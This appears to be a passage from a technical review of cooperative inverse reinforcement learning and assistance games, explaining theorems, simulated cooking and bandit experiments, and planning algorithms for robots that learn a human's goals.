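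They call a game *action-separable*, at a given state and belief, if every possible goal has an action with leverage and all of these actions cost nothing. Their Theorem 1 states that in such a game the teaching human and the pragmatic robot are an optimal pair, in the limit where both β and β_R grow large. The result covers the next step and the rest of the game.

In the proof, the human's action identifies her goal, so the robot's belief in that goal goes to 1. From then on, the two act as a fully informed team would. Signaling the goal loses no reward, so their total reward equals what they would have earned if the robot had known the goal all along. No pair of policies can do better for any goal. Because the two players share one reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone.

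The staples game does not meet these conditions. There are infinitely many possible values of θ and only three actions, so each action has to stand for a range of goals. Teaching also requires the human to give up some reward, 0.02 when θ is 0.49. Yet teaching recovers almost all of the lost reward, even though the robot never learns θ exactly. Teaching can therefore still help in a game that fails the conditions, but Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the result is optimal. Lazarski and Fisac do not estimate how many realistic tasks are action-separable. Their one worked case has two goals and two relevant actions, and it leaves out odd moves, such as putting a block far from the structure.

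### People who do not know what they want

Both theorems assume that θ exists and that the human knows it. This is reasonable when someone wants a particular shape or a cup of coffee, but much less reasonable for larger questions. People's preferences are clear in familiar situations but may be vague or contradictory elsewhere, and turning them into anything like a reward function may take a lot of thought.

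Whether the robot assumes that the human knows her own reward function affects what it asks her. Suppose the woman in the kitchen asks for coffee whenever she is tired and, when the robot checks, says she is sure. If the robot makes this assumption, it has no reason to ask anything else. If it treats her answer as a partial account, it might ask whether she would still want coffee if it stopped keeping her awake, or if it meant losing a night's sleep. A mistake about coffee does little harm, but a far more capable system that pursued one confidently stated aim, such as making money, could do great harm before anyone found out what that aim left out. Pragmatic reasoning can increase this risk because it lets the robot become certain after a single deliberate action.

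Some later models relax the assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences can change between rounds, though she still observes the current ones each time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) goes further and lets the human begin without knowing what she likes.

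A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, whose average payouts the player learns by trying them. In the assisted version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees only her suggestions. Here θ describes the payouts, and neither player knows it at the start. Regret is the reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time.

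Chan and colleagues first consider a human who already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other. If the robot pulls the arm she has suggested most often, its total expected regret stays finite however long they play. The same strategy can fail permanently when the human is still learning. Suppose she knows the reward from one arm but not the other, and always suggests the one that looks better so far. After a few unlucky pulls, she may stop suggesting the unknown arm even if it is better. If the robot then keeps pulling the arm she has suggested most, she never sees the further results from the unknown arm that would change her mind.

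A better robot keeps showing her new evidence. It pulls every arm occasionally, less often as time passes, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero, provided that she suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. Pulling every arm helps her find out what she likes, and a robot that assumed she already knew would have no reason to do it.

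They also found that, as in the staples game, the behaviour that earns most alone is not always the most useful to the team. Suppose each pull pays either 0 or 1, and the person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, suggesting the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. Alone, she keeps abandoning good arms after one unlucky pull, and her regret grows in proportion to the time she plays. But the robot knows which arm it pulled, so it can work out from her next suggestion exactly what that arm paid. It can then use the best possible bandit strategy as though it had seen the payouts itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing without help.

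This works only if the robot has the right model of her rule. With that model, the robot raised the win-stay-lose-shift player's reward by 3.75 compared with playing alone. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best arm lowered her reward by 1.97. Chan and colleagues simulated four kinds of suboptimal learner, and this second robot harmed three of them and helped the other somewhat.

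No robot can make up for a human whose actions carry too little information. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f when there are N arms, the human's suggestions must contain at least (1−f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

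These results answer part of the objection by showing that a robot can help someone who has not yet tried the options, and that her behaviour can still guide it. However, the simulated humans follow fixed rules and do not choose to teach. Signalling also becomes less attractive when the human's own choices take effect, because telling the robot about a bad payout may mean pulling a worse arm. The model also assumes that each option has a definite reward and that she recognises it when she receives it, so it does not cover someone whose preferences conflict, or who enjoys something that she would reject on reflection.

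In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine a person who cannot rank some of her options. They prove that if she is forced to choose between two such options, she will look less than fully rational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. A Boltzmann model would account for this switching by assigning the two options about the same value. But being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. If she valued coffee and tea equally, adding a free biscuit to the tea would make her choose the tea, whereas if she cannot compare them, she may still be undecided.

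Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model should allow for incomparable options. That would require changes to both theorems, because each identifies the human's best response by comparing total rewards. If she could not rank the possible outcomes, there might be no largest total.

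## Simulated tasks: how often the team gets the goal right

A proof that teaching helps in some game doesn't show how much it helps in a typical one. To measure that, researchers replace the person with a program whose goal and habits they choose, run it with a robot many times, and count how often the pair achieves the goal. They can change either the program's habits or the robot while keeping the other the same, which is hard to do with real people.

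### Demonstrating a map of rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their navigation experiment on a grid. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered the robot while its learning algorithm recorded the path. The robot then started again from a random square and steered itself. Each square's reward depended on its distance from a few fixed centres. Each centre had a random weight between −1 and 1, so it could be a place to seek out or avoid. The robot knew the centres' locations but not their weights.

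In every condition the robot used maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes. With rewards of this kind, the robot adds up how much time the human spends near each centre, then looks for weights that would lead a slightly careless expert to spend the same time near each one on average.

One simulated human was an oblivious expert, who took the path with the most reward. The other gave an "instructive" demonstration, choosing the path τ that scored highest on this formula:

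φ(τ)·θ − η·‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the time the path spends near each centre, so the first term is the path's reward. φ_θ lists the times that a careless expert with the true weights would average. The robot needs to see these times to infer the right weights, so the second term penalises a path that would mislead it. η sets how much reward the human will give up for a clearer path.

Suppose there are two centres, worth 1 and 0.8 per step, and the human has ten steps to divide between them, ignoring walking time. Suppose a careless expert would average six steps at the better centre and four at the other. An oblivious expert spends all ten at the better one and earns 10, but her times differ from the careless expert's by four steps at each centre, so the penalty is 32η. Splitting her steps six to four would earn her 9.2 with no penalty, so the formula scores this split higher than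 the expert's path whenever η is above 0.025. A robot that watched the expert's path would underestimate the second centre, because it would expect anyone who valued that centre at 0.8 to spend some time there.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested maps with 3 centres and maps with 10, using 500 random sets of weights and giving each set to both demonstrators. They mainly measured the robot's regret from acting on its inferred weights. They also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and how differently a careless expert would move under each. The instructive demonstration did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). Because the measures correlated only weakly with one another, their agreement is more informative than if they all tracked the same thing. The advantage on the two secondary measures was larger with 3 centres than with 10, and the researchers concluded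 that fewer centres are easier to teach.

These statistics show that the advantage was consistent across the random maps, but not that it was large. The regret measure also covers only the robot's performance after it took over. It does not subtract the reward that the instructive human gave up by taking a detour, which would count in a full CIRL game, as the 0.02 she sacrificed did in the staples game. The experiment therefore shows that a literal robot learns more from a teaching human, but not exactly how much the team gains.

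A follow-up experiment varied how careful the robot expected the human to be. The robot could learn nothing from her path if it expected random movement, and it learned little if it expected perfection, because many different sets of weights share the same best path. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate carelessness, even though the human was choosing her path deliberately. In the two-centre example, a perfect expert would never spend four steps at the second-best place, so a robot that expects perfection has no good explanation when the human does. A robot that allows for some carelessness can infer that the second centre is worth nearly as much as the first.

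### Sandwich or soup

In the cooking task that Malik and colleagues used, the human and the robot work at the same time, whereas on the grid the human finished before the robot began. The two possible recipes are a sandwich, which takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the recipe she wants and 0 otherwise. She cannot tell the robot which recipe she wants, and the robot starts with no expectation either way.

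In Malik and colleagues' example, the robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. An oblivious cook who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, because she needs them all. One who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread. If the cook starts with tomatoes, the robot can infer that she wants soup. If she starts with meat or bread, its belief that she wants a sandwich rises only to 0.6, the highest it can reach in this task with an oblivious cook.

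A teaching cook who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because no sandwich contains them. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing in the first round. An oblivious cook would never wait, since waiting gets her no closer to a meal. The robot infers from the wait that she wants a sandwich, because a teaching cook who wanted soup would have started with tomatoes.

Waiting need not stop the team from finishing the meal on time. If the meal has to be ready in two rounds, as in a small pilot study that the same researchers ran with people, the cook and the robot have four turns between them. A sandwich needs only three units, so they can spare one turn. Soup needs four, so a cook who wants soup has no turn to spare. Waiting is therefore a reliable signal that the cook wants a sandwich.

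Malik and colleagues kept the number of ingredients at three and varied the number of recipes. The optimal CIRL pair made the right recipe every time. The IRL pair, in which the cook was oblivious to the robot's learning and the robot expected this, failed up to half the time.

### Misreading and duplicated work

Malik and colleagues attribute the IRL failures to the robot's confusion after the first round. However, an oblivious cook also interferes with the robot. Because she chooses as though nobody else were cooking, she may make meat when the robot does, and neither recipe calls for two units of meat.

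We can count the two kinds of failure in a simplified version of the task. Suppose both recipes are equally likely, there are two rounds, and the quantities must be exact. The cook and the robot choose at the same time, but at the start of each round they can see what is already on the counter. The robot begins with meat.

Out of every twelve meals, six should be sandwiches and six should be soups. The oblivious cook starts three of the sandwiches with meat, which spoils them. She starts the other three with bread, and the robot correctly guesses that she wants a sandwich. She starts two of the soups with meat, which spoils them, and two with bread, which fail because the robot again guesses a sandwich. She starts the last two with tomatoes. The robot then knows that she wants soup, but one unit of bread and one of tomato remain, and half the time she and the robot make the same one. The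 pair gets four meals right, losing six to duplicated work and two to the robot's wrong guesses.

Another cook knows what the robot will make and plans around it, but assumes that it already knows the recipe. She never duplicates its work. After the robot's meat, a sandwich needs two units of bread in three turns, so making bread first and waiting seem equally good to her. Soup needs one unit of bread and two of tomatoes, so she may start with either. If she chooses evenly in both cases, she starts with bread in six meals out of twelve. Waiting or starting with tomatoes reveals the recipe, but bread leaves the robot with even odds between the two, so it guesses wrong in three of those six meals.

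| The cook | Right meals out of 12 | Lost to duplicated work | Lost to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Plans around the robot's work but not its uncertainty | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Plans around both, and so teaches | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight meals that separate the first cook from the last come from sharing the work properly, and three come from teaching. The exact split depends on the rules. Under these rules, the robot would do better starting with bread, because a sandwich needs two units of it. With the oblivious cook, it would then get seven of the 12 meals right, lose three to duplicated work and lose two to misreading. That 42% failure rate is similar to the rates Malik and colleagues report.

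With either opening, duplicated work causes more failures than the robot misreading the recipe. Even a robot that inferred the recipe perfectly would still fail on the meals lost to duplicated work. The gap between CIRL and IRL on this task therefore probably overstates the effect of teaching.

### Sixteen pairings of cook and robot

The comparisons so far changed the cook and the robot together. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, in a version with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated a teaching cook and an oblivious cook, with a perfectly rational and a Boltzmann-rational (here, mistake-prone) version of each. They then trained one robot for each of these four cooks. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

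| Actual cook | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, rational | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.94 |
| Teaching, makes mistakes | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.91 |
| Oblivious, rational | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Oblivious, makes mistakes | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.41 |
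| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

The cook's behaviour affects success far more than the robot's model of her. On average, pairs succeed 93% of the time with a teaching cook and 55% with an oblivious one, compared with 77% with a pragmatic robot and 71% with a literal one.

The literal robot that expects no mistakes succeeds every time with a rational cook who is teaching it, even though it assumes that the cook is ignoring it. The two-recipe task shows how this can happen. If the robot sees bread, it gives a sandwich a probability of 0.6, which is enough for it to help make one. A cook who wants soup only has to start with tomatoes, and the robot will identify the right recipe in either case. She should avoid waiting as a signal, because a perfectly rational cook working alone would never wait. The robot therefore gives waiting a probability of zero under both recipes, and Bayes'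 rule can't tell it how likely each recipe is.

This resembles the kitchen example with even odds of coffee and tea, where the robot's interpretation affected how sure it was but not which pot it fetched. The robots in the cooking task also began with no preference among the recipes. A robot that started out nearly convinced of the wrong recipe might have needed the pragmatic interpretation, but this experiment did not include such a robot.

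A literal robot that expects mistakes does worse with a teaching cook, succeeding about three quarters of the time, because it partly discounts a clear signal as a possible mistake. The same caution helps when the cook is oblivious and does make mistakes. In that case, this robot scores 0.484, the best in the row.

Mistakes also do much less damage when the cook is teaching. They lower her average from 0.94 to 0.91, while the oblivious cook's average falls from 0.70 to 0.41. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the team more robust. The Boltzmann formula may explain part of this, because it makes an action less likely the more value it loses. A teaching cook, unlike an oblivious one, includes the robot's response when she values an action, so she gives a low value to an ingredient that would send the robot towards the wrong recipe and seldom picks it.

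Small differences in the table deserve less weight. On average, a robot that expects exactly the cook it gets should do at least as well as any other robot. Yet with the rational oblivious cook, the literal robot that expected her scored 0.698, while a pragmatic robot that expected a teacher scored 0.743. Chance or imperfect planning probably explains this. The paper's error figures can't establish whether the difference is due to chance, because they are about as large as the spread between single successes and failures and so give little indication of how precise the averages are.

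The gap between the rows is much too large to dismiss in this way, but it doesn't measure the effect of teaching alone. The oblivious cook ignores the robot's work as well as its uncertainty, so some of her failures probably come from duplicated ingredients.

In a follow-up on the same task, Malik and colleagues replaced the two levels of reliability with ten kinds of behaviour. The cook could be perfectly rational, Boltzmann-rational with β at 1 or 5, or "ε-greedy", which means that she picks an action at random 1% or 10% of the time and otherwise takes the best one. Each of these five cooks came in a plain version and a version biased towards waiting, who got an extra reward of 0.25 every time she did nothing. The bias is a demanding test because a robot that interprets waiting as a message could easily misread a cook who simply likes to wait. As before, teams did much better when the cook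 taught, and her teaching also made them less sensitive to her other faults.

The small differences between the robots are specific to this task. In the bandit experiments by Chan and colleagues, a robot with the wrong model could be worse than no help.

### When the robot's interpretation decides the outcome

Earlier, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated kitchen, ChefWorld, in which the outcome depended on how the robot interpreted the cook's actions. The cook and the robot make soup or salad from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either of them can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the cook cannot finish either meal alone.

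In one example, the cook wants soup but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A literal robot assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe. In that case, a cook who wanted salad might also wait, expecting the robot to chop the spinach. The literal robot therefore keeps its wrong belief, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach herself to make her goal clear. It concludes that she wants soup, and they make it.

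The cook does the same things in both cases, so the improvement here comes entirely from the robot. The reason is the robot's wrong starting belief, as in the earlier example of the woman who wanted tea and the robot that was 80% sure she wanted coffee.

Fisac and colleagues based their model of the cook on psychological studies of how people teach. The cook sees the robot's move before making her own, then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The value she gives each action includes the help she expects from the robot later. Her choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses, so Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other.

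They then compared CIRL with standard IRL on games with four recipes, where the robot started out considering each recipe equally likely. The table shows how often the team made the right meal.

| How reliably the cook chooses | IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The reward for the right meal is 1, so when β is 1, a cook is less than three times as likely to choose an action that guarantees the meal as one that ruins it. With a cook this unreliable, neither method does much better than guessing among the four recipes. When β is 5, the cook is about 150 times as likely to choose the good action as the bad one, and CIRL succeeds more than twice as often as IRL. A CIRL team whose cook has a β of 2.5 does about as well as an IRL team whose cook never makes a mistake.

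This comparison separates teaching from the division of labour better than the sandwich task does. The IRL cook in ChefWorld acts as if the robot knew the recipe, so she can plan around its help. She resembles the second cook in the twelve-meal count, who shares the work properly and ignores only the robot's uncertainty. The gap between 71% and 100% for rational cooks should therefore come mostly from teaching and the robot's interpretation of it. The table does not show how much each contributes, because both change between the columns.

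Every CIRL score in these simulations also benefits from perfect agreement about what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Swapping the colours works just as well as matching them, which seems more natural, as long as both players use the same code. The simulations compute both policies together, so the codes always match. The 97% and 100% figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for real kitchens.

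### What the robot can gain when nobody teaches

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, study a different advantage of the cooperative setting, one that does not depend on teaching. They compare two ways to build a robot. Under reward learning, the robot infers a reward function from human feedback, then acts on it in a separate step. Under assistance, a single policy covers both learning and acting. They treat the human as part of the robot's environment, so the robot can plan for what she will do, but she does not teach it strategically.

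One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie before it knows which filling the person wants. It can make the dough first and choose the filling later. Suppose the dough and the filling take one turn each, the pie must be ready in two turns, and the person's preference becomes clear only after the first. A robot that finishes learning before it acts will run out of time, while one that makes the dough as it waits will finish the right pie every time, even though it learns the preference no sooner.

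An assisting robot can also ask only about things that affect its next decision. If there are no cherries in the house, it does not need to ask whether the person likes them. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this behaviour in small example environments. Their work therefore shows what an assisting robot can do that a reward-learning robot cannot, but it does not estimate how often this would matter in practice.

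Malik and colleagues let both robots act while they learn. The IRL robot begins with meat because both recipes need it. The advantage of acting early therefore doesn't explain why CIRL did better in the sandwich task, though the gap would have been larger if the IRL robot had only watched.

A robot that acts can also change what it learns. Suppose the robot in the coffee-and-tea kitchen could fill the kettle itself. If it leaves the kettle to the woman, she might fill it whether she wants coffee or tea. If the robot fills it first, she will grind the beans if she wants coffee and have no job left if she wants tea, so what she does next reveals the drink. The robot learns this without her trying to teach it, by doing a step that both drinks need anyway.

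Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They look for "critical decision points", states where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot scores each state by measuring how much the probabilities of the person's next actions differ between each pair of goals, then adding up the differences. In the kitchen with an empty kettle, a woman who wants tea always fills it and one who wants coffee fills it half the time, which gives a score of 1. Once the robot has filled the kettle, the two women never do the same thing, and the score rises to 2, the maximum for two goals.

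The robot looks several moves ahead and scores the possible futures. It favours actions that suit many goals, so that it does little harm if its guess is wrong, and futures in which the person's actions would change its belief the most. It takes the first step towards the highest-scoring future, watches what the person does, and plans again. In one example, the ingredients on the table could become a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients instead of putting anything in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to decide where the kale goes, which shows the robot which dish she is making.

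Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes for oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. The simulated person followed a valid sequence of steps for her recipe and did not choose steps to inform the robot. She and the robot took turns, with her always moving first. The recipes allow too many orderings for the robot to compare her actions with every one, so the researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 sequences per recipe to estimate her goal from what she had done so far. On sequences held back from training, the network identified the right recipe 84% of the time.

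Ghose and colleagues compared their robot with two others. One chose actions mainly to gain information, and it took many steps that did not fit the person's recipe. The other, called Bayesian Delegation, updated its belief about the recipe from the person's actions, but because recipes share steps, its belief stayed spread over too many of them. They report that their robot identified the goal earlier and more accurately than either.

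The same approach also helped in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person wants the robot to remain ignorant. By steering the person towards choices that revealed information, the robot caught her sooner than it did by exploring at random or by chasing her whenever she was visible. An opponent has no reason to teach the robot, so this gain must come from the robot's own actions.

None of these comparisons includes a person who teaches, so they cannot show whether a robot that draws out information this way would still benefit from teaching. Teaching could add less, because the robot has already arranged for the person's ordinary actions to reveal her goal. The robot's approach could also make teaching more effective, because its shared steps leave the person more distinctive actions to signal with.

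In the only other direct comparison from 2026 covered here, Lazarski and Fisac calculate the beliefs of a literal and a pragmatic robot at one step of the block-building task, but do not report success rates over many games. Most of the evidence on success rates therefore comes from small problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies of assistance games, including the one by Malik and colleagues, used small, simple worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals.

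## Solving the cooperative problem, from small games to large building tasks

The simulated games stayed small partly because a cooperative game takes far more computation to solve than an IRL problem. An IRL robot can plan around a fixed human policy. In a CIRL game, the human's best action depends on how the robot will respond, and the robot's response depends on the policy it expects her to follow, so the designer has to work out both policies together.

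### A coordinator with too many options

Planning for several agents who each know different things, a problem called a decentralised POMDP, is very hard in general. Algorithms that solve any such problem need doubly exponential time, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is easier, because the only private information in the game is θ, which never changes.

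The cooperative game can be solved by imagining a coordinator that sees everything both players see but does not know the human's goal, θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that names an action for every goal she might have. She applies the rule to her actual goal, and the coordinator uses her action to update its belief about θ before issuing the next instructions. Since the coordinator is a single agent that cannot see the whole state, its problem is an ordinary POMDP, and its best plan gives an optimal pair of policies for the original game.

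The difficulty is the number of rules. In the kitchen there are four: always fill the kettle, always grind beans, fill the kettle for tea and grind beans for coffee, or the reverse. In general there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, where |A^H| is the number of human actions and |Θ| the number of goals. The coordinator also chooses one of the robot's |A^R| actions. With four actions each and five goals, it has 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 possible instructions at every step, and with ten goals it has over four million. A robot that expects an oblivious human considers only its own four actions.

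The gap widens when the robot plans ahead. A two-step plan specifies an action now and another for each thing the human might do next. If the human has four possible actions, a planner with four options has 4⁵ = 1,024 two-step plans to compare. A planner with 4,096 options has 4,096⁵, or about a billion billion, before it discards any that could never be best.

### Calculating the human's action from the robot's plan

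Malik and colleagues found that the coordinator doesn't need to search through the human's rules. The human knows her goal and can see the state, so once the coordinator has proposed a plan for the robot, it can calculate what she would do under each goal.

Their method changes the Bellman update, the standard step for working out the value of a plan backwards from the end of a task. Suppose the planner has already valued every plan that starts at the next step, and has stored a separate value for each combination of state and goal. It now considers a longer plan p, in which the robot takes action r and then, if it sees the human take action a, follows the stored plan p_a. The update has three parts:

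1. For a given state and goal, find the value to the human of each action a. This is the average value of p_a over the states that a and r could lead to.
2. Assume that she takes the action with the highest value.
3. Record that value, discounted and added to the present reward, as the value of p for this state and goal.

In symbols, with s′ standing for the next state:

V(s, θ; p) = R(s, θ) + γ · max_a Σ T(s′ | s, a, r) · V(s′, θ; p_a)

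After repeating this for every state and goal, the planner weights the values by the robot's belief and picks the plan with the highest average. At each step it chooses only among the robot's |A^R| actions, which means 4 options instead of 4,096 in the example with five goals. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut finds an optimal pair of policies, because the update never discards the human's best action.

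In the kitchen, where the robot acts after seeing the woman's first job, it has four possible plans. The table shows her best job and the resulting reward under each plan.

| Robot's plan | If she wants coffee | If she wants tea | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetch the coffee pot | Either job, 1 | Either job, 0 | 0.5 |
| Always fetch the teapot | Either job, 0 | Kettle, 1 | 0.5 |
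| Coffee pot after beans, teapot after kettle | Beans, 1 | Kettle, 1 | 1 |
| Teapot after beans, coffee pot after kettle | Kettle, 1 | Either job, 0 | 0.5 |

The third plan is best, and under it the woman teaches by grinding beans whenever she wants coffee. The coordinator would have reached the same answer by trying all sixteen combinations of these four plans and the woman's four rules.

Malik and colleagues timed both versions on their cooking task with two ingredients. The cook and the robot each had three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. This table gives their timings and adds the coordinator's number of options.

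| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third recipe tripled the coordinator's options but multiplied the standard method's time by almost 90, because the extra options compound over the steps of a plan. With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified method took five seconds.

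For larger games, they added the same idea to POMCP, which estimates the value of plans from random simulations instead of calculating it exactly. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version earned an average reward of 0.63 and the ordinary version 0.43, though both results varied widely. In the largest games, with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, the modified version was the only one of three methods to find a solution within 30,000 simulations.

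### Allowing for mistakes

The coordinator's rules assume that the human follows instructions perfectly, but the modified update can drop this assumption. In the second step, the planner works out how likely she is to choose each action and averages over them, instead of taking the highest value. Malik and colleagues require only that these probabilities depend on the values of her actions, which already include the robot's later replies. The Boltzmann formula meets this condition. The update doesn't cover a woman who fills the kettle first out of habit, because her choice doesn't depend on those values.

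Allowing for mistakes can change which plan is best. Suppose β is 2 and the robot follows the third plan in the kitchen. A woman who wants coffee grinds beans 88% of the time and otherwise gets the teapot, and one who wants tea fills the kettle 88% of the time. The plan is therefore worth 0.88 under either goal. Always fetching the coffee pot is worth 1 if she wants coffee and 0 if she wants tea. So a robot that is already more than 88% sure she wants coffee should fetch the coffee pot whatever she does, because a signal for tea would probably be a mistake.

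### One round instead of a full search

The modified update still requires planning over every belief the robot might come to hold, which Lazarski and Fisac consider too slow for a robot that must decide while it is working. Their one-round method plans as though all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the present step. Under this assumption, the human and the robot can then act as one fully informed agent, so the planner can calculate the value of each future state separately for each goal, using ordinary planning with no hidden information.

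At the current step, the method runs the round of best responses described earlier, from the literal robot to the teaching human to the pragmatic robot. The running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|. With four goals, four human actions and four robot actions, there are 64 combinations to evaluate.

The method then checks whether the same action is best for two goals and whether signalling a goal would lose some reward. If either is true, it reports that it cannot solve the game instead of giving the designer a bad plan. The first check alone rules out many games, including the example with five goals and four human actions, where two goals would have to share an action. The modified Bellman update could still solve that game, but it would take longer.

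### Two halves of an agreement

All these methods compute an optimal pair of policies, one for the robot and one for the person, on the same computer. A designer can install the robot's policy, but the person has to find hers on her own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to later work.

A person can use a panel of five unlabelled buttons to tell a robot which of five objects to fetch. Any code that gives each object its own button is optimal if both players use it, and there are 120 such codes. If the person and the robot each solve the game perfectly but choose among these codes independently at random, the robot brings the right object one time in five on average, no better than if it ignored the buttons and guessed.

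The one-round method avoids this by having both players start from the way someone would act alone, which works when that behaviour favours one code over the others. It doesn't help with the buttons, because a person acting alone has no reason to prefer any of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study another possibility, in which the two play many times and learn to coordinate from the results.

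In each round of the game, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action, but never her preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward. The two learn separately, with no shared controller. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies for the whole sequence of preferences, chosen in hindsight.

They prove that both players can run efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1−1/e, or about 63%, of this benchmark. Any shortfall below 63% shrinks roughly as 1/T^¼ after T rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code, so that the human can use a sequence of actions to announce a new assistant policy, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

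### Where the 63% comes from

Suppose the woman has ten buttons and might want any of a hundred drinks. The robot can bring one of a hundred trays, each holding a different selection, and the reward is 1 if the tray includes the drink she wants. The robot assigns a tray to each button, and she then presses a button whose tray has her drink, if there is one. If all the drinks are equally likely, the best policy uses the ten trays that together hold the largest number of different drinks. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten trays.

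A simple method is to keep adding the tray that brings the most new drinks. At each step, the chosen trays fall short of the best possible set of ten by some number of drinks, and at least one tray in that best set must add a tenth of this shortfall or more. Each pick therefore leaves at most nine tenths of the shortfall, and after ten picks at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, remains. As the number of buttons grows, this limit rises towards 1/e, or 37%, so the method always gets at least 63% as many drinks as the best set.

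Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that choosing an assistant's policy always has these diminishing returns, even when the human's actions also affect the reward directly. Their own algorithm solves a smoothed version of the problem, in which the assistant can choose fractions of replies, and then rounds the solution to whole replies.

In 1998 Feige proved that approximating the tray problem better than this is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the limit to learning by proving that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the best joint reward with a shortfall that shrinks at a useful rate. RP = NP would mean that fast algorithms using random numbers could solve every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

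The 63% figure is the level of coordination that separate learners can always reach with a reasonable amount of computing, even in the hardest games. Many games are easier. In the staples game, for instance, the oblivious human and the robot running IRL earned over 99% of what the optimal pair could earn. The guarantee therefore does not show that two cooperative learners would do better than a standard IRL pair.

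### What the human would have to compute

The human does most of that computing. The assistant can use a standard learning algorithm that requires only the assistant's own actions and the rewards it receives. It runs one copy for each human action, so in the tray example it would learn separately which tray works best for each button. The human runs the algorithm for the whole team. Before each round, she gives it every preference she has had so far, obtains a policy for herself and one for the assistant, and follows her own. To do this, she must know all the assistant's possible replies and what each would be worth to her under every preference.

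She must also change her policy rarely, because if she kept improving her code, the assistant would always be learning an old one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore design her algorithm to switch policies rarely and the assistant's to adapt quickly after each switch. A person might do something similar by keeping to a habit until the robot has learned it, but the proof does not cover such informal versions.

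The assistant also has to see the reward after each round. In the kitchen, the robot would need to find out whether the woman got the drink she wanted. Each round contains only one action and one reply, so the result doesn't cover a long task such as cooking a meal.

Finally, the sequence of her preferences must not depend on what the players do. Suppose there are three preferences and only two signals, and an adversary chooses each preference after watching all the earlier rounds. The adversary can always find a preference that the players will get right at most half the time. The best fixed code, chosen with hindsight, would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The players therefore lose at least a sixth of a point per round relative to that code, however long they play.

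### Building houses in Minecraft

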